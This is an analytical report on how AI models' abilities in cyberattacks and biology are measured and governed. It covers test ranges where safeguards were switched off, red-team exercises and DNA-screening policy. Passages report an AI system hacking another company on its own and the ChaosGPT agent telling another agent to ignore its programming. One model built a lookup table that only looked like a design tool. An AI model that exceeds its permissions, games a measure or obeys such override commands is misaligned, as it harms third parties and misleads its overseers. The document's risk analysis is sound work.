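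Successful runs were typically cheap. The median time and cost were 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its runs, which would have less than a 5% chance of happening if its true success rate were below about 78%. The figure for GPT-6 Astra is a little less certain because it leaves out unfinished runs, some of which might have failed.

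Tests by the security company Irregular suggest a large improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol, but a less absolute one than the change from complete failure to complete success implies. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, success on a set of tests using real software and hardware rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenges in the top "Elite" category.

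Both sets of results could be right, because improvements on individual steps compound over a whole attack. With 20 independent steps, a model that passes each one 80% of the time completes the attack in about 1% of runs, while one that passes each 99% of the time completes it in about 82%. The completion rate on a range can therefore give little warning before a model completes it, so it is useful to record partial progress too.

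### The conditions behind the December result

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards because it wanted to measure what the models could do, not what a customer could get from them. OpenAI reports that in its tests of attempts to bypass those safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. A novice with an ordinary account would therefore have a much harder time than AISI did.

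The network ran automated protection software, but no person or AI system investigated alerts or tried to stop the attack (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). The median run took more than 15 hours, which would give a real security team time to notice and respond if the attack set off alerts and somebody was watching for them. The results cannot show how often that would happen.

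A setup error also gave the models more initial access than the institute intended. They could reach protected parts of the network without first taking over the machines on its outer edge, so they skipped work that a real attacker might have had to do. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time even with this access, so the range was still not easy. But these runs don't show whether the two newer models would have succeeded without the error.

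The range also differed from a real company in other ways that could make it easier or harder to attack. It was small, it lacked recent security updates, and one standard protection was turned off because that protection worked poorly in the simulation. The range had no real users and none of the forgotten old systems that large organisations accumulate, both of which attackers can exploit. It also did not include cloud services, which most organisations rely on.

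The institute did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. It noted that human guidance, better supporting software or a larger budget could all improve the results. But a test without human help is more relevant to the threat of a person who hands the whole job to a model. OpenAI includes this kind of delegation in its "Critical" capability threshold for cybersecurity. One way a model can reach the threshold is by devising and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal.

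### Attacks on real organisations

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) provides evidence from outside the test networks. Its *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, published on 24 November 2026, reported a marked rise since September in AI-assisted attacks. The attackers were using agent software that security professionals had originally designed to test their own defences. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) adds that some attacks caused downtime and others gave the attackers a foothold inside a network.

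These attacks were much less inventive than the ones on Zero Energy. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency found no new weaknesses in these attacks, and that the agents used tools attackers could already get. Compared with people working by hand, the agents were faster and more thorough, learned from failures immediately and cost little to run. Good security practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen.

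An attacker can cause more harm by using an existing method on more targets. Suppose a person can try 20 organisations in a month and breaks into 2% of them, an average of 0.4 successes. An AI agent that tries 2,000 in the same time would average 10, even if it breaks into only 0.5%. A biological project that takes months of physical work is much harder to repeat at this scale.

The NCSC's findings are stronger evidence of this increase in scale than of novices becoming attackers. The agency described what the agents did, but not how skilled their users were. Experienced criminals who automate their routine work and beginners who delegate all of it could produce similar attacks. Either group could increase the number of attacks, but only the beginners would add to the number of people able to carry them out.

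Attackers also seem to be using weaker models than the ones that beat Zero Energy. The NCSC attributed the falling cost of attacks largely to agent software combined with cheap open models, which anyone can download and run, or with illegally resold access to commercial ones. Users can remove the safeguards from an open model, so the institute's test with safeguards off may indicate what attackers will be able to do later. In 2025, open models were six to ten months behind the best models on cyber tasks, and AISI has since found a narrower gap. The institute cautions that the narrower gap does not predict whether open models will match the most recent advances.

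In principle, models can already break into real targets, not just simulated ones. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in July that an AI system trained to look for security weaknesses had hacked another company on its own. A single incident does not show how often an attack on a typical company would succeed.

How often attacks succeed will depend partly on defenders, who can use AI too. The agents' activity is currently noisy enough to detect easily, though the NCSC warns that attackers may develop stealthier software. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that technology suppliers are already finding and fixing far more weaknesses than before. But David Chismon, one of the NCSC's technology chiefs, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders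 in the short term, because autonomous defence is not yet mature enough to rely on. Sperisen and colleagues want future tests to include active defenders. This would make the tests more realistic but also more expensive, and each result would depend on how good the defenders were.

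## How do assessments treat materials, equipment and access?

Most studies do not test whether a person could get the laboratory, equipment and materials that dangerous work requires. Researchers who want to measure skill have to provide these, because participants cannot demonstrate skill without a place to work. Cyber ranges also give models some initial access.

### What the researchers supplied

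For the Active Site trial, Hong and colleagues provided a laboratory at biosafety level 2, the second of four standard levels of containment. Participants chose materials from an inventory that also listed things they did not need, which tested whether they could recognise the right materials but not whether they could buy them. The DNA pieces came ready-made, and participants could send their products for analysis daily and get results within 24 hours. An ethics board had approved the work, so participants did not have to hide it or fear arrest.

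The other main trials with human participants also provided whatever the task required.

| Trial | What researchers supplied | What they withheld or left out | What they measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active Site, laboratory biology | Stocked laboratory, safety training, pay, 156 hours | Written procedures, help from other people, study at home | Whether finished samples met a set standard |
| Los Alamos pilot, laboratory biology | Laboratory, and expert guidance after a failed first attempt | Expert guidance on the first attempt | Whether bacteria made a harmless protein |
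| Scale AI and SecureBio, biology on a computer | Written tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest | All physical work | Accuracy of answers |
| RAND, cyberattacks | Simulated targets, eight hours | Real targets | Completion of a staged attack |

Supplies can affect results even in a stocked laboratory. Hong and colleagues relaxed their standard for virus production because they had given participants only small amounts of one starting material. They set the new standard at about the level their own staff could reach. Under the original standard, some participants might have failed for lack of material, and the researchers would have counted this as lack of skill.

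### Does this make the risk look larger or smaller?

Both groups in the Active Site trial used the same kind of laboratory, so the comparison between them is fair. But the trial's success rate does not measure a lone offender's chance of success. Hong and colleagues warn against concluding that their participants could have set up a working laboratory themselves.

A rough correction would multiply the trial's rate by two numbers:

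chance outside the trial ≈ trial rate × *a* × *m*

Here *a* is the chance that the person gets a suitable laboratory and materials without anyone stopping them, and *m* is how many times more likely success becomes with extra time and with help that the trial ruled out. About 5% of the AI group completed the core tasks. If *a* is 10% and *m* is 3, multiplying the three numbers gives a 1.5% chance of success outside the trial. If *a* is 50% instead, the chance is 7.5%. The trial's rate is higher than the chance outside the trial when *a* × *m* is less than 1, and lower when it is more than 1.

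These values are invented, and the trial measured neither of them. But *m* could easily be well above 1. The trial's 156 hours are about four weeks of full-time work, and a year would be roughly 13 times as long. An offender can also study at home and ask other people for help, although asking may attract attention.

For a lone amateur, *a* is probably well below 1, because a laboratory costs money and suppliers may ask questions. A well-funded group might have much less trouble. The same trial result could therefore overstate the danger from the amateur and understate it from the group.

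The correction also assumes that AI has no effect on *a*. Suppose AI doubled people's chance of getting a laboratory and materials but made no difference to their work at the bench. A trial that supplied the laboratory would find no uplift, although AI would have doubled their overall chance of success.

### Public controls and their legal status

Companies that make DNA to order can screen each order by comparing the requested sequence with a list of sequences linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. They can also confirm who is buying and whether the purchase makes sense for that customer. These checks do not depend on where a customer got their knowledge, so they could work equally well whether the source was a textbook or a chatbot.

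*The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces US screening back to 2002, when scientists showed that they could make a virus chemically. In the mid-2000s, private groups developed screening software that DNA companies could use voluntarily. A US government framework from April 2024, described in ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, required anyone receiving federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA from providers that met its requirements. In May 2025, the president ordered agencies to revise or replace that framework.

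The White House issued the replacement on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the order's deadline, and it takes full effect in October 2027. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, a commentary from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit, describes the requirements. Recipients of federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA, and machines that make it in the laboratory, only from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen orders with software that the US standards agency, NIST, has verified. They must also check customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.

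The policy has stronger enforcement than the 2024 framework. NIST will test suppliers and their software instead of relying on the companies' own assurances. Researchers who violate the policy can lose their federal funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years, and the violation can also count against their institution.

However, the policy is a condition of funding, not a general law, and a later administration could change it. Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House, would put screening into law. According to Policy Soup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026), the House bill dates from 31 August 2026 and is with the Energy and Commerce Committee. NTI wants Congress to combine the two bills and apply the rules to every supplier, whether or not the buyer has federal money.

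In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) describes parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand, and argues that US rules may spread without a treaty because foreign companies would have to meet them to sell to American customers.

Laboratory biosafety rules govern how people store and handle biological material. In the United States, the law requires laboratories to register before they hold listed pathogens and toxins, while much of the wider oversight of genetic research is a condition of public funding. Access to specialised biological AI tools, such as those that predict the shape of a protein or design a molecule, depends mostly on their developers. Many release their tools openly. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) notes that others publish only part of the method or data, to protect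 a commercial product or to limit misuse.

Knowing how often these controls stop someone would help assessors estimate *a*, but they are unlikely to find a public figure. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Joshua, Janika and Tessa, 2026) lists the 2030 DNA screening goals of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder that helped pay for the Active Site trial. One goal is for more than 80% of providers to screen both orders and customers. Another is for disclosures to leave enough uncertainty that a bad actor can't tell which providers might accept an order. Withholding that information is sensible for security, but outsiders then have to estimate the strength of the controls without seeing the most useful evidence.

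### Can AI agents rebuild a tool that its developer withholds?

A few evaluations test whether AI could change what people can access. The UK institute and SecureBio published one, *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026), in October 2026. It tested whether four AI agents could build working versions of three biological AI tools from published descriptions. One tool designs small molecules, and its developers have never released its code. The other two design protein sequences and protein structures, and are openly available.

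The agents received training data, one graphics processor and 12 hours. They saw either the summary or the full text of the paper that introduced the tool, and had no access to the internet or the original code. The researchers also tried Claude Fable 5, but it refused, so the results come from the strongest models that would attempt the task. Each agent had three attempts at each tool with each amount of information, for 72 attempts in all.

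The score was the rebuilt tool's performance on one measure, as a percentage of the original's. On the closed molecular tool, all four agents averaged between 99% and 102%. On the protein-sequence tool, their averages ranged from 77% to 110% when the agents had the whole paper. The original training code reached 89% when the researchers ran it for the same 12 hours on the same type of processor, so the better agents did at least as well as the tool's developers would have under those limits.

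An agent could score above 100% without building a better tool, because the agents worked towards a single measure while the original developers had wider aims. For the molecular tool, that measure was whether the designs were chemically valid, and a valid molecule may not be useful.

No agent clearly rebuilt the protein-structure tool, the most complex one. GPT-5.6 Sol appeared to match it, but 86% to 98% of its structures were near copies of known ones, because it had built a lookup table instead of a design tool. This failure is weak evidence about what agents could do with more resources, since the original code also scored zero after 12 hours.

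Agents may have succeeded in some attempts partly by recalling details they had not been given. An AI judge found signs of such recall in 17 of the 24 attempts at the protein-sequence tool, but in only three of the 24 attempts at the closed tool. The closed tool is the better guide to what happens when a developer withholds its code.

Each attempt cost about $13 to $31 on average. For comparison, Muthupandiyan and colleagues note that dozens of academics worked on an earlier effort to retrain a leading protein-prediction tool from scratch. Withholding code is therefore a weaker control than it used to be, at least for simpler tools. But the researchers supplied the training data, just as Active Site supplied the laboratory, and someone outside the test would have to obtain that data. Muthupandiyan and colleagues therefore suggest that control over data deserves more study. Even a complete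 copy of a tool would produce only designs, which someone would still have to make and test.

### Agents and identity checks

The UK institute had earlier tested a different kind of access in RepliBench, a 2025 set of tests of whether an AI model could copy itself to other computers and keep running there. The model would need money and computing power to do this, so some of the tasks involved the identity checks that companies run on new customers. Models from early 2025 completed many of the separate tasks but struggled with these checks. The latest results in the institute's trends report are from the third quarter of 2025, before the large improvement in agents that the institute measured on its cyber ranges.

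An agent that passed such a test might be able to open an account that needs a similar check, with no person involved. This would matter a great deal for an AI system acting alone, but less for biological misuse, because physical goods have to go to an address where somebody can receive and use them.

An agent's failure is weak evidence that a human offender would also fail, because a person already has an identity. Checks restrain people mainly by giving the company a chance to refuse and by leaving a record that investigators can use later, and a test of agents measures neither effect.

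### A simulated laboratory

In November 2026, OpenAI described a test of laboratory automation in its system card for GPT-6.2, the document that reports the model's safety testing. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes the description. Sequitur Research, which ran the test, asked GPT-6.2 Astra to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulation and to design a way to check the results. The work would take several weeks in a real laboratory. The model had to plan the experiment, operate instruments, handle samples, recover from mistakes and interpret data, without further guidance once a run had started.

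A model that did well in a simulation would show that it can connect many steps that question sets test separately. This would be stronger evidence of practical ability than a good written plan, because the model has to deal with the consequences of its own earlier choices. But a simulation includes only the problems its builders put in, and living material often causes problems that nobody expected.

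The simulation also assumed an advanced, well-resourced facility. An assessor could therefore use a success to judge what the model might do for someone who already controls such a facility, but not how a novice would gain access to one. OpenAI has not yet set a threshold for how much ability on this test would be concerning.

### If customers can buy the skill

Contract laboratories can do the hands-on work for a customer, so some people conclude that automation will make access the barrier instead of skill. An unskilled person would then be stopped only if a supplier turned them away.

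The earlier example of 100 people with the same harmful aim shows how many customers suppliers might have to refuse. Twenty had the information, five had the skill and, if the two were independent, one had both. If laboratories would do the skilled work for anyone with a workable plan, all 20 informed people could succeed, and the laboratories would have to turn away 19 of them, or 95%, to bring the number back to one. If AI then gave everyone the information, the laboratories would have to turn away 99 of the 100.

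The change may not be as bad as the example suggests, because a refusal can have further consequences. The new US policy requires DNA suppliers to report suspicious orders they cannot resolve, so an attempt to buy may also alert the authorities. Governments can also regulate sales, whereas they have few ways to control who learns a skill.

Customers may also be able to buy only some of the skill they need. A laboratory can do the hands-on work, but the customer still has to specify it and decide what to do when the result is unclear. Jia and colleagues think these skills take longest to learn. AI agents might provide this judgement in future, but in Gamow Labs' test they rarely chose the right next experiment. For now, automation seems more likely to help people who understand the science but lack time or equipment than to help complete novices.

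Moving the burden to suppliers also makes things harder for legitimate customers. Suppose a company has 100,000 customers and one of them intends harm. If the company's checks flag 95% of harmful customers and 1% of legitimate ones, staff will have to review about 1,000 legitimate customers to have a good chance of finding the harmful one. Sentinel Bio's goals for 2030 include keeping genetic material cheap and easy for legitimate customers to obtain, which will be hard if reviews are slow.

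The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI were among those who signed FAI's June 2026 open letter, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Later that month, US senator Ossoff (2026) quoted the letter's warning that the knowledge barriers to biological weapons may "meaningfully erode" when he wrote to the White House about the risk.

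Leaders of American companies that make synthetic DNA also signed the letter, so AI companies were not alone in asking that industry to manage a danger that AI products may increase. The DNA companies have a commercial reason to want a law, since a company that pays for screening is at a disadvantage against one that does not. Hopkins counts the industry's support as one source of the policy's momentum, but lists regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules to suit themselves, among the risks.

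## How do AI developers decide whether a model gives dangerous help, and to whom?

Before releasing a model, the leading AI companies decide for themselves whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. They compare the model's abilities with a capability threshold, the level at which the company has said it will apply stronger safeguards. A threshold usually describes the type of person being helped as well as the weapon, because help that is useless to an expert may be decisive for someone with less training.

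### The person in the threshold

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 defines two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a known type of weapon and use it to catastrophic effect. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it can stand in for the rare experts whose scarcity is now the main barrier to new kinds of weapon. For CB-2, Anthropic imagines a well-resourced team that would otherwise have to recruit one of a few world-leading specialists.

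The CB-1 person may have no laboratory, materials or practice, so a complete test of CB-1 would have to cover all three. The CB-2 team has money and staff but mainly lacks knowledge and judgement. Written tests and expert opinion therefore give more direct evidence about CB-2, although it is the harder level for a model to reach.

OpenAI's nearest equivalents are the "High" and "Critical" levels of its Preparedness Framework. In the April 2025 version, a model is High if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, and Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. OpenAI counts anyone with a basic relevant technical background as a novice, so the term includes people with more experience than the novices in the Active Site trial. OpenAI first treated a model as High in biology in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent.

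The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework refers to actors with low to medium resources, so it classifies people more by their means than by their training. That November, the company judged that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the framework's level. These decisions are at least a year old, and both companies have released stronger models since.

### Acting before the evidence is clear

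Anthropic can apply the safeguards for a threshold without showing that a model crosses it. It did so with Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, when the company still called the relevant level ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for that model covers a trial of how much it helped people plan to acquire a weapon, along with expert assessments and written tests. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 gave help at the ASL-3 level, so it released the model with ASL-3 safeguards.

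This precautionary rule makes sense if one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. Suppose that omitting necessary safeguards is 50 times as bad as applying unnecessary ones. The company should then apply safeguards whenever it thinks there is more than about a 2% chance that the model is over the threshold. If it waited until it was 95% sure, it would leave many dangerous models without safeguards.

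Anthropic still applies the rule to CB-1. In September 2026, it wrote that it was hard to say with full confidence whether Mythos 5.1 passes that threshold, and that it had "conservatively treated" earlier models as passing. The document's opening summary states more firmly that the model has CB-1 capabilities, so someone who reads only the summary could mistake a precaution for a finding.

During 2026, Anthropic began to take precautions over CB-2 as well. *Claude Fable 5*, its June system card, covers Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model. Anthropic placed the model below CB-2 but thought that, without safeguards, it could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The public can use Fable, which has stricter filters, while Anthropic offers Mythos to organisations it has vetted.

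Anthropic reached the same classification for Claude Opus 5 in July and for Opus 5.5 in that model's *System Card* (2026). *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the Mythos 5.2 system card, reports that Anthropic again decided against CB-2 for that model.

| Model | Release in 2026 | Did Anthropic judge that it crossed CB-2? | Biology safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 9 June | No, but "much less clear" than for earlier models | Expanded |
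| Claude Opus 5 | July | No | The same as for the earlier Opus 4.8 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | No, with some uncertainty | Expanded |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | No | Expanded |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 9 November | No | Strong filters for the public, vetted access to Mythos |

Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 have the same classification, but only Opus 5.5 got the expanded safeguards, so outsiders can't fully tell from the classification how worried the company is. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes keeping the existing thresholds as red lines and adding warning levels between them, based on which bottlenecks a model has eased. This would make decisions about models that fall between thresholds easier to follow, although each new level would need its own evidence.

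Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists an updated CB-2 threshold for novel weapons, so the company may not have judged all five models against the same wording.

### Why Mythos 5.1 stayed below CB-2

Mythos 5.1 did well on the automated tests that Anthropic considers relevant to novel weapons. In one, it had two hours to find patterns in data about biological sequences and design better sequences. On average, its best designs beat those of at least three-quarters of 57 human specialists, and its predictions beat those of roughly nine in ten. In another, it had to predict which altered versions of a harmless virus's outer shell would assemble correctly, and did better than a simple use of a specialised biology model. Anthropic regards these skills as necessary but not sufficient for designing something new.

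The decision against CB-2 therefore depended mainly on people's experience of using the model. Much of this came from red teaming, in which testers act as attackers to find out how much a model would help them. Experts in biology and chemistry developed catastrophic scenarios with Mythos 5.1, then rated how feasible the scenarios were and how much the model had helped. The scale for help ran from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert).

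The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. Two of the three chemists thought the model was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while the third gave it 0. No expert has yet given any Anthropic model a 4. The experts rated the scenarios as largely feasible, but they had guided the work themselves, so some of that feasibility probably came from them.

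Anthropic also asked its STEM Fellows, scientists working at the company, to attempt a harmful design. The model contributed a good deal, but reviewers found the plans only marginally feasible because of gaps in the laboratory and operational details. The fellows said they needed their own subject knowledge to ask questions that got useful answers.

From this work, Anthropic identified four weaknesses that it considered disqualifying for CB-2:

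- The model recombined published ideas but rarely produced new ones, and it tended to return to the same design however people prompted it.
- Its strategic judgement was poor. It accepted the user's framing of a problem, and its plans were too optimistic until somebody challenged them.
- It almost never invented references, but it sometimes misreported what real papers had found.
- It gave guesses as firm figures and made plans that ignored stated limits, such as a shortage of laboratory space or staff.

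Better prompts and supporting software reduced some of these problems, but the shortage of new ideas remained. The testers had mostly used an earlier version without safeguards, which may have had worse faults. Anthropic said this modestly reduced its confidence.

An expert could catch several of these faults more easily than a beginner, who would carry the mistake forward. The faults are therefore also evidence against classifying the model as CB-1, where the user has only basic training. A wrong quantity can ruin work on a known weapon as thoroughly as work on a new one. Anthropic still treats the model as CB-1, which is consistent with its precautionary rule.

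The results of one exercise were harder to reconcile with the decision. Five biologists with PhDs, each paired with an expert in using AI models, had 16 hours to develop a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two of the biologists were plant-disease specialists and three were general microbiologists. The specialists' teams scored slightly higher overall, but graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best general team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure.

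Anthropic concluded that generalists with the model largely overcame the gap in expertise, while specialists kept a modest advantage because they noticed technical details that the model had missed. This is some evidence that AI can replace part of a specialist's knowledge. But every team had the model, and the specialists were not world-leading, so the exercise did not test whether AI can replace specialists in the way CB-2 describes. A closer test would have included a leading specialist working on the same problem without AI.

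### How much rests on expert opinion

The experts' ratings of Mythos 5.1 are only estimates of uplift, because there was no comparison group. Seven of nine participants in the crop exercise said the task would have been impossible without the model, but nobody attempted the task without it.

*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, agrees that the model probably falls short of CB-2 but objects to how few people the decision depends on. The review estimates that there may have been fewer than ten experts. If 15% of comparable experts would give a model the top rating of 4, there would still be about a 23% chance that none of nine randomly chosen experts would do so. The fact that no expert gave a 4 is therefore fairly weak evidence.

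The review also argues that Anthropic may have underestimated the model on the sequence-design test, because the human participants had perhaps two to ten times the resources the model did. Its larger criticism is that Anthropic disclosed no independent assessment of the biological and chemical evidence, although it had given outside testers access for other risks. An outside assessor with access to the unpublished results could check whether they support the company's conclusion and publish an opinion without revealing the dangerous details.

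The evidence for Mythos 5.2 had similar limits. In two 16-hour exercises, 27 of 32 participants said they could not have finished in time without it. Graders estimated that people would need 15 working days to reproduce the results without the model, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no team's report has ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found that the model still misjudged which ideas were new and which details mattered.

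The graders' estimates suggest that the model can save a lot of time without producing a workable plan. A team could use the time saved to try more ideas but would still need someone who could recognise a good one.

Mowshowitz agrees with the decision on CB-2 but calls such assessments ultimately "a function of vibes", because Anthropic has not stated what result would have changed its decision. He also doubts that the method would detect a sudden improvement in advance. A fixed score would make the decision easier to check, but the test would have to measure the relevant ability. Mythos 5.1 passed several numerical benchmarks while failing in ways that only experienced users noticed.

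### Does a threshold confuse information with ability?

None of the testers had to make anything in a laboratory, and the automated evidence for CB-1 comes from written and computer tasks. These include two long virology exercises on which Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87, just above Anthropic's 0.80 mark for notable ability. People who think hands-on skill is the main barrier can therefore object that Anthropic treats information as if it were ability, especially since the 2025 laboratory trial found no significant effect on completion.

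Anthropic accepts part of this objection. It plans to drop one of its automated tests because it increasingly doubts that a good score means a design would work biologically. It also acknowledges that short tests designed to bring out particular skills may not reflect how people use models in real research.

But Anthropic has also argued that a sufficiently advanced model offers more than information. Unlike a website, it might be able to help people as soon as they get stuck in an unfamiliar process, and to supply practical knowledge that is hard to find elsewhere. That makes it reasonable to expect some effect on lab work, though only a trial with physical work could show how large it is.

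Such trials take much longer than the gaps between model releases. The Active Site trial took more than a year. Anthropic released the five models in the table within five months, and Opus 5.5 came out three weeks after Mythos 5.1. A company that waited for a similar trial before adding safeguards would leave several generations of models without them.

This is a good reason to act on written evidence first, but it doesn't justify never running the trial. Results from an older model could still show how well scores on written tests predict success in a laboratory, which could help companies interpret later models' scores. Companies also choose their own release dates, so a company that wanted better evidence before a particular release could wait for it.

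The precaution also has drawbacks, since scientists use much of the same knowledge to develop vaccines and treatments. Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that some medicines began as research on toxins, but warns that skilled attackers can use this ambiguity to make harmful work look like ordinary science. A filter strict enough to stop these attackers will also block some legitimate scientists.

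### Novices or trained scientists?

Most of the large uplift trials have studied people with little experience. Some people who work on biosecurity think this is the wrong group to study, because trained scientists already have skill and laboratory access and may need help with only one or two gaps. Scientists also know what to ask and can recognise a bad answer, so they should benefit from a better model sooner than novices. If so, a company that waits for novices to succeed in a trial will be late to notice the danger.

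Two past cases offer some support for this view. Aum Shinrikyo's weapons programme included people with advanced scientific training, and US investigators concluded that a government biodefence researcher carried out the 2001 letter attacks.

The case for studying novices is that they far outnumber experts. The United States has very roughly 300 million people who are not biologists and perhaps 200,000 with biology PhDs. If one person in a million in each group wanted to commit mass murder, there would be 300 novices and 0.2 experts who did. Each expert would have to be 1,500 times as likely to succeed as each novice for the two groups to pose an equal threat.

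However, the effect of AI depends on how much it raises each group's chance of success. Suppose it raised the novices' chance from 0.001% to 0.003% and the experts' chance from 5% to 10%. The novices would account for 0.006 extra expected successes and the experts for 0.01, even though there are far fewer experts. If the novices' chance rose to 0.01% instead, they would account for 0.027 extra expected successes. All these success rates are invented, and harmful intent may not be equally common in both groups, so the calculation shows only that neither group can safely be ignored.

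Trained scientists are harder to study because they differ so much from one another. A researcher with three years of experience and a professor with twenty may both count as experts, so chance differences between two small groups could hide the effect of AI. A crossover trial avoids much of this problem by having each person do two matched tasks, one with AI and one without, in random order.

If people's results on the two tasks correlated at 0.8, a crossover trial would need only about a tenth as many participants as a trial with two separate groups. The researchers would have to find equally difficult tasks and make sure that people did not use what they learned from the first task on the second. They would probably also need to measure speed and quality, since many experts would finish either way.

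Anthropic's thresholds leave a gap between CB-1, which describes people with basic training, and CB-2, which describes a well-funded team that needs a world-leading specialist. A competent scientist who lacks knowledge of one neighbouring field fits neither description well, yet the biologists' median rating of Mythos 5.1 describes almost exactly the help such a scientist would want. A model can also help a well-resourced team significantly without crossing CB-2, because that threshold requires the model to replace the missing expert. Intermediate warning levels would be most useful if they covered these cases.

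### Five cases involving working scientists

In September 2026, Anthropic published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, which presents evidence that trained scientists were using its models for research with possible military uses. The report describes five biology cases and many more involving cyberattacks, surveillance and fraud. Anthropic believes no other private firm had publicly shared such evidence about biological weapons before.

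The scientists worked in countries where Anthropic does not offer its services, and they or their intermediaries got round its restrictions. Some used Claude to draft grant applications or plan studies, while others used it to analyse data or design molecules. Much of the work could have served either medicine or weapons. Several projects had state support, and one application named a military research institute.

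Anthropic's filters had mixed results across five projects. In one, they blocked the original request, but the service the scientists were using later began sending such requests to other companies' models. In another, they limited a researcher to older, weaker models, which Anthropic judged gave mostly clerical help. The other three went ahead largely unhindered. In one of them, Claude Opus 5 drafted a whole grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and experimental design.

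Anthropic had intended its filters mainly to keep novices from recreating known weapons, so the filters did not cover much of this work. The cases therefore support the argument that safeguards built around novices can miss trained people. They are much weaker evidence of uplift, because nobody knows how the same scientists would have done without Claude. Help with a grant application may also save a scientist time without making the research more likely to succeed.

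Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm or present the cases as evidence of an imminent threat. It withheld the names of the people, institutions and countries involved. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that it did so partly because it was uncertain about the researchers' aims. The headline suggests a weapons effort more strongly than the evidence does.

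Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder (2026) in *Anthropic report* that the cases do not show whether or how the research was connected to a state weapons programme. To judge that, he would want the researchers' publications, funding and institutions, and other evidence that the country had an active programme. Military involvement proves little by itself, since the US military also pays for research on infectious diseases to protect its troops.

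The scientists' efforts to conceal their identity are ambiguous too. Koblentz said that secrecy can be a sign of a weapons programme, but that scientists may simply want the best available tools. Even a researcher's honest account of their aims might not show whether the work is for a weapons programme. Anthropic points out that most of the thousands of scientists in the Soviet programme believed they were doing basic or defensive work.

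The five cases also can't show how common such research is, because Anthropic chose them as notable examples. When it searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Anthropic withheld the details outsiders would need to check how it classified these efforts.

Anthropic concluded that filters alone cannot separate good from bad intent in advanced biology, and that it should reserve the most capable help for vetted users. Vetting would make it harder to use a false identity. But the people in these cases were real scientists, so checking their qualifications would not have been enough. The company would also have to judge their institutions and the purpose of their work, and it would have much less information than Koblentz thinks that requires.

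## Does a failed malicious agent show that the risk is low?

In April 2023, an anonymous programmer told an AI agent to destroy humanity and posted a video of what it did. The agent, called ChaosGPT, ran some web searches and sent two tweets. This was an early malicious-agent demonstration, a public run of an AI agent told to pursue a harmful goal. Some people concluded from its failure that there was little to fear, while others saw the attempt as a warning.

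### What ChaosGPT did

ChaosGPT was a modified copy of Auto-GPT, free software that lets a language model split a goal into steps and work through them without a new prompt for each one. It could browse the web, save files, run code and send tasks to other AI agents. According to The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI*, the programmer's instructions described it as a "destructive, power-hungry, manipulative AI". The programmer gave it goals that included destroying humanity, dominating the world and becoming immortal, and set it to keep running until it had achieved them.

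Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to 'Destroy Humanity'* (2023) describes a video in which ChaosGPT searched for the most destructive weapons available and found a news article about a Soviet nuclear bomb tested in 1961. It then assigned some of the weapons research to a second agent, which replied that it was focused only on peace. ChaosGPT told the second agent to ignore its programming, but this did not work, so it went back to searching alone. It also tweeted, from an account with 19 followers, that humans were destructive and selfish and must be eliminated.

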